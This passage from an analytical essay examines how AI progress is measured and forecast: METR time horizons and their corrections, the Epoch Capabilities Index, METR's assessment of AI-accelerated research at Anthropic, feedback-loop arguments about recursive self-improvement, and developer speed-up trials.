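| Cap every task at eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and corrected times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counterintuitively, a better record on short tasks lowers a model's horizon. A few odd failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length than it would without them.

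Errors in the human times also inflate the best models' horizons, because the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose times came out too high. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. He thought correcting for these errors might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though he could not rule out a larger effect or a much smaller one.

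Nearly all of the drop on private tasks came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good. Barry took this as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the result. Training on the public tasks could also have caused a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

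These corrections are small for a long-range forecast. Going from 12 hours to five hours and 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, which delays any later forecast date by about four months at the 3.6-month rate. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate does not change. In a reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28–47%.

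An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it. Revising the task suite also changed the measured growth rate, cutting the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

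On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours, which is above that limit.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Earlier that year, *METR Time Horizons* had estimated a tenfold yearly rate from Time Horizon 1.1 and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow as quickly. The overall trend did not yet show this slowdown.

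The update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones, chosen because AI research depends on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

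The difference plausibly comes from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics. A good choice of research question is much harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's older tasks all had automatic scoring, so they were the kind that training helps most. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

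Task length is also a poor way to describe research that depends on judgement. A person can spend an afternoon or a month writing a useless test, so a forecaster can't infer much from the time spent about whether another person, or a model, could do the work well. Extending the 3.6-month trend to year-long software tasks doesn't show when models will have the judgement that research needs.

### Whether ten times longer means ten times harder

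METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Under this assumption, each doubling in task length lowers a given model's odds of success by the same factor, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

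They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, from who got what right. For METR's tasks, it means that a task which only the strongest models solve counts as hard, however long it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve f:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log human time)

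The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and span the same height on METR's chart.

This mostly affects GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. Some of the growth METR recorded as models crossed that range required only a small gain in ability. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method did on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

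They did not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their ability estimates without converting them into time, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. They suggested that METR's method may have been measuring a general ability on its tasks and expressing it in minutes. If so, the trend is a sound record of progress, but the values in minutes are only approximately right.

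More important, the flat stretch makes forecasts about longer tasks less certain. Nobody predicted it from the design of the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks of weeks or months should stay on the straight line. Another flat stretch above 30 hours would mean that AI systems could complete month-long tasks much sooner than the table of doubling times implies, while a steep stretch would delay that point.

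Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of extra capability. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of extra heat at any temperature. He concludes that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" have no clear meaning, because the shape of any graph depends on what somebody chose to plot. He is right about the shape, but a forecast of when models will manage a month-long task does not need equal units, only a trend that continues in the forecaster's chosen unit. The flat stretch illustrates why a trend in hours might not continue.

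METR's choice of curve is also a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a simpler rule, in which the chance of success shrinks by a fixed proportion for each extra minute of human work. Both ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats the results as summaries of one benchmark rather than measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down. They depend on the people who set the times and the kind of problem.

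METR agrees with much of this. Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model, and considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

### Cleaner tasks than real work

METR has also said repeatedly that a time horizon does not carry over to jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so that the comparison between people and AI is fair. Most work depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of a particular code base and the wishes of other people. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and says someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

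METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, scores dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, judged the whole result. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field one order of magnitude behind software will reach today's software horizon in a year if its own horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in almost two years if it doubles every seven months.

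In some fields, task length hardly predicts whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to which video-understanding tasks AI could do, and a 2026 study that found the same for a wide range of office and other work. A time horizon for such a field would mean little.

The largest discrepancies appear in comparisons with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the outcomes of tasks their staff give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures to estimate 80%-success horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's work and nine minutes for Google's. METR-style benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the horizons forecast in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal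 horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

If the ratio stayed at 33, forecasts for real work would come true five doublings late, which is 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. If the ratio kept growing, the growth rate itself would be wrong for real work, and the delay would not be fixed.

Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. METR had not measured the newest models, so he inferred their horizons from another index, which adds a second uncertain conversion. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. METR removes broken and confusing tasks from its suite, but employees ask for things that are vague or impossible, or lose interest halfway through. If more than a fifth of requests fail for such reasons, even a perfect assistant would not reach 80% success at any task length. Naam discusses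 impossible tasks in his replies to critics. Such tasks could explain much of the gap at 80%, though they would not obviously explain why it has widened.

### When a long project is many short ones

In March 2026, Cotra raised a different doubt, which points towards earlier dates. Longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and several people couldn't usefully share the work, because each step depends on the result of the last. Writing a simple browser game takes a day and splits a little more easily, though the parts affect one another. A month of software work benefits from a written plan and a list of separate jobs. Work that would take one person years nearly always goes to a team, which divides it into stages.

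Very long tasks may therefore be collections of shorter ones. In the extreme case, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some copies would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records for the copies that took over from them. An AI would then need a horizon of 80 hours, rather than 2,000, for a year-long project. Starting from five hours in November 2025 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 80 hours in early 2027 and 2,000 in the middle of 2028, so a forecaster's assumption about splitting projects moves the forecast date by almost a year and a half.

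Cotra doubted the extreme case. People on a large project benefit from a shared sense of its purpose that no list of jobs captures, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for strangers to carry out each piece might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than any human team would, so she expected the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software.

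METR had partly anticipated the problem. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A task belongs in the suite only if it is a single piece of work that nobody can trivially divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. That rule is easy to apply to tasks of a few hours. If Cotra is right, very few software tasks of several months would meet it, and METR would struggle to find enough to extend the scale. She suggests that a year of a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture might qualify.

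A METR staff member proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A one-hour repair would still count as about an hour, while a project that takes one person a year might count as a few weeks. Measured growth for the same models would then be slower at the top of the scale, and forecasters would have to re-estimate both the doubling time and the task length that matters.

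## Index points and research speed-up as units, 2025–2026

METR ran low on long tasks within about a year of its first time-horizon chart, and most benchmarks eventually become too easy in the same way. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are too close to rank them, but a test hard enough for these models is far too hard for older ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale.

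### How benchmark scores become points

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They assume that each model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

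A program estimates C, D and α together, adjusting them until the formula fits the models' actual scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still end up on the same scale, because other models share benchmarks with each of them.

The formula fits equally well if every C and D rises by the same amount, or if the scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match. The zero point and unit size are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them for the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses each model's best score on each benchmark and leaves out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

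### What a gap of ten points means

Ten index points is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. It equals about 0.42 in the original paper's units. A gain of that size raises a score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 89% on one with a slope of 5. On the steeper benchmark, though, a model already at 98% gains less than two percentage points.

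Epoch AI calls absolute values on the index meaningless, and the scale has no maximum. A 10% higher score therefore doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable or can do 10% more of anybody's job. A forecaster using the index has a supply A and a growth rate g but no requirement R, because nobody knows what score a human-level system would get.

Most forecasters therefore convert points into another unit. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so ten points would mean tasks four times as long. The fit was close, with ability explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but the paper's data covered only past models.

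Ho and colleagues used such a conversion to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. Their formula counts all 168 hours in a week, so this is about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. The 95% range runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The yearly gain in ability was uncertain by only about 20% either way, but the range is twelvefold because the conversion to hours is exponential.

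### The scores up to November 2026

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (by definition) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (by definition) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

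The latest record, which Globaia also gives as 174, is above that trend. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 168 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. Extrapolations of the index made in 2025 have so far been too late because they assumed too low a growth rate. One record is weak evidence, though. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, and scores also change when new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave that model 166, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it 169.

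### What a straight line can hide

On this scale, steady progress in points corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. Neither describes growth in useful ability. A company may get little value from a model that completes 60% of its tasks and a great deal from one that completes 99%, so equal increases in points could add very different amounts of value. Epoch AI similarly cautions that although the index is linear, other things people care about may not be linear in its units.

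The choice of tests may also help to keep the line straight. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. Few models do well on the newest tests, so the fit has little information about how hard those tests are, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty.

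A single number also conceals differences between models. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167), so a company using the overall score to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

The speed-up may also be confined to certain kinds of work, which is a more serious problem for forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April and found a clear acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

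Epoch AI then tried the leading models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The main danger in using index points is therefore in converting them to general usefulness. A forecaster who treats the two as equivalent will probably give dates that are too early for work whose quality is hard to check.

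### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR used index points for a new purpose, to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. The unit was AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which includes models the company has not released.

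Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
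| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

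Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, that includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The public scores support some acceleration, but the 80% figure is based almost entirely on METR's judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

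The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that figure from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

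### A jump, a steeper slope or a late arrival

A one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in pace affect a forecast differently. Suppose a target is 60 points away and scores rise by 15 points a year. A one-time jump of 10 points shortens the wait from 4 years to 3.3, while doubling the pace shortens it to 2.

Looking only at Anthropic's public models, one could conclude that capabilities jumped when the company introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, and then kept improving at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. METR's own line rises by about 29 points a year. If five points still meant one doubling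 of the time horizon, horizons would be doubling every two months, much faster than the 3.6 months METR measured across public models. Either Anthropic's internal models are improving much faster than public models, or five points no longer correspond to one doubling.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation for the change in pace, which is that Anthropic may have been late in getting the full benefit of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger asks why anyone should attribute Anthropic's change to AI assistance when OpenAI's had an ordinary cause.

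This is a good objection to relying on the public graph. If METR has an answer, it is presumably in the redacted evidence. The next year should help settle the matter, because a late benefit from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic's pace steady or falling, while AI that increasingly speeds up its own development should keep raising it.

### From index points to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a forecast from METR's report. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She starts from a doubled pace of progress and infers how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to produce it.

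Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Only the algorithms have sped up. If the two normally contribute equally, doubling their combined pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast:

2 × (1 + 1) − 1 = 3

If training compute normally contributes half as much as algorithms do, the answer is 2.5. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, so faster work alone brings less than proportional progress. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which output is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experiment compute. With compute fixed, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

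Every step after METR's estimate depends on an assumed conversion factor: the split between algorithms and compute, the square root, and the allowance for harder ideas. The table shows the effect of the first two. It omits the allowance for harder ideas and assumes that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Labour needed if it matters as much as experiment compute | Labour needed if it matters half as much |
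|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

The range in METR's estimate, which looks fairly narrow in index points, becomes enormous in labour.

Staff reports of speed-up are weak evidence, though Cotra found it reassuring that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An earlier Anthropic survey had found a median speed-up of two times among heavy users, and wunan doubted even that figure in *wunan's Shortform*.

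### The "naive extrapolation" and the loop behind it

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". It would compound if better models sped up research further, which would produce better models sooner.

A simple example shows how this can give such an early date. Suppose Anthropic now makes a year's worth of its old progress in six months, and each further year's worth doubles the pace again. The next takes three months, then six weeks, and so on. The total is

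6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

If each year's worth of progress raises the pace by only 20%, the same series adds up to three years. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the series never converges. METR's data cover only one change of pace, so they can't show how large the next one will be. The rate of compounding is therefore another assumption, and a forecaster who sets it too high will predict too early a date.

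Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model included a similar feedback loop, breaks this one into three links in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): more index points provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more index points. He asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating while compute stays fixed.

If each point of progress leads to half a point more, the total effect is two points. If it leads to 0.9 points more, the total is ten, and at 1 or above the total has no limit. A small error in estimating any link in this feedback loop can therefore change the forecast from a useful boost to an explosion.

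Davidson now thinks the link from points to labour is much stronger than he once did, since a moderate rise in the index came with a large increase in what AI contributed. He is less sure that labour can replace compute. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute counts against economists who expected an immediate bottleneck, but one could still appear later. Finding some algorithms may also require training at larger scales. He changed his view of the last link, from effort to points, only slightly.

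Progress was faster whether or not AI caused it. If labour contributed less than METR thinks, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the last link. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but that an intelligence explosion may or may not follow. Even without one, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

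Cotra's date is more exposed to error than Davidson's conclusion because it depends on every link holding and continuing to strengthen. The greatest risk is that a missing input, such as compute for experiments, would make the date too early. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. People who follow the field closely have also recently underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

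### Code written and research led by AI

Anthropic also publishes more direct measures of how much work its models do. Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Capabilities did not improve 45 times as fast. A standard formula for speeding up part of a job gives one reason. If coding takes up a share s of the work and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

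1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding is half the work and k is 45, research goes just under twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require coding to be 92% of the work. AI also helps with other parts of research, so these figures don't cap its total contribution, but they show why lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. The extra code may also be less valuable, because engineers will try things that were once not worth writing. A forecaster who uses code as the unit leaves out the choice of experiments and the compute to run them, and will tend to predict progress too early. The share of code is also a limited unit because it can't rise much above 90%, however good the models become.

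The share of research led by AI is a more relevant measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this research data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% late that year. An S-shaped curve, which often describes the spread of a new technology, passes through the same two points but reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027.

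The definition of "led" is a bigger problem than the curve. A model might lead many routine projects while people make the few decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds. The last 10% could then take longer to automate than the first 90%, and a forecast based on this share would put full automation too early.

### Developers who felt faster

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 that shows how misleading people's impressions of AI assistance can be. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, a figure *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also gives.

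The developers misjudged the time by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report to eightfold, which is still very large. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same when people hand over whole projects instead of asking for help with single tasks. Forecasts based on self-reported speed-ups could therefore predict dates that are too early.

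A forecast based on the trial would now give dates that are too late. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says newer data suggest that recent models do speed developers up. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. This left the study with the tasks where AI made the least difference.

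Time per task had also become a poor measure. Many developers were running several AI agents at once, so a task could take as long as before while the developer finished three others. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and has begun looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.
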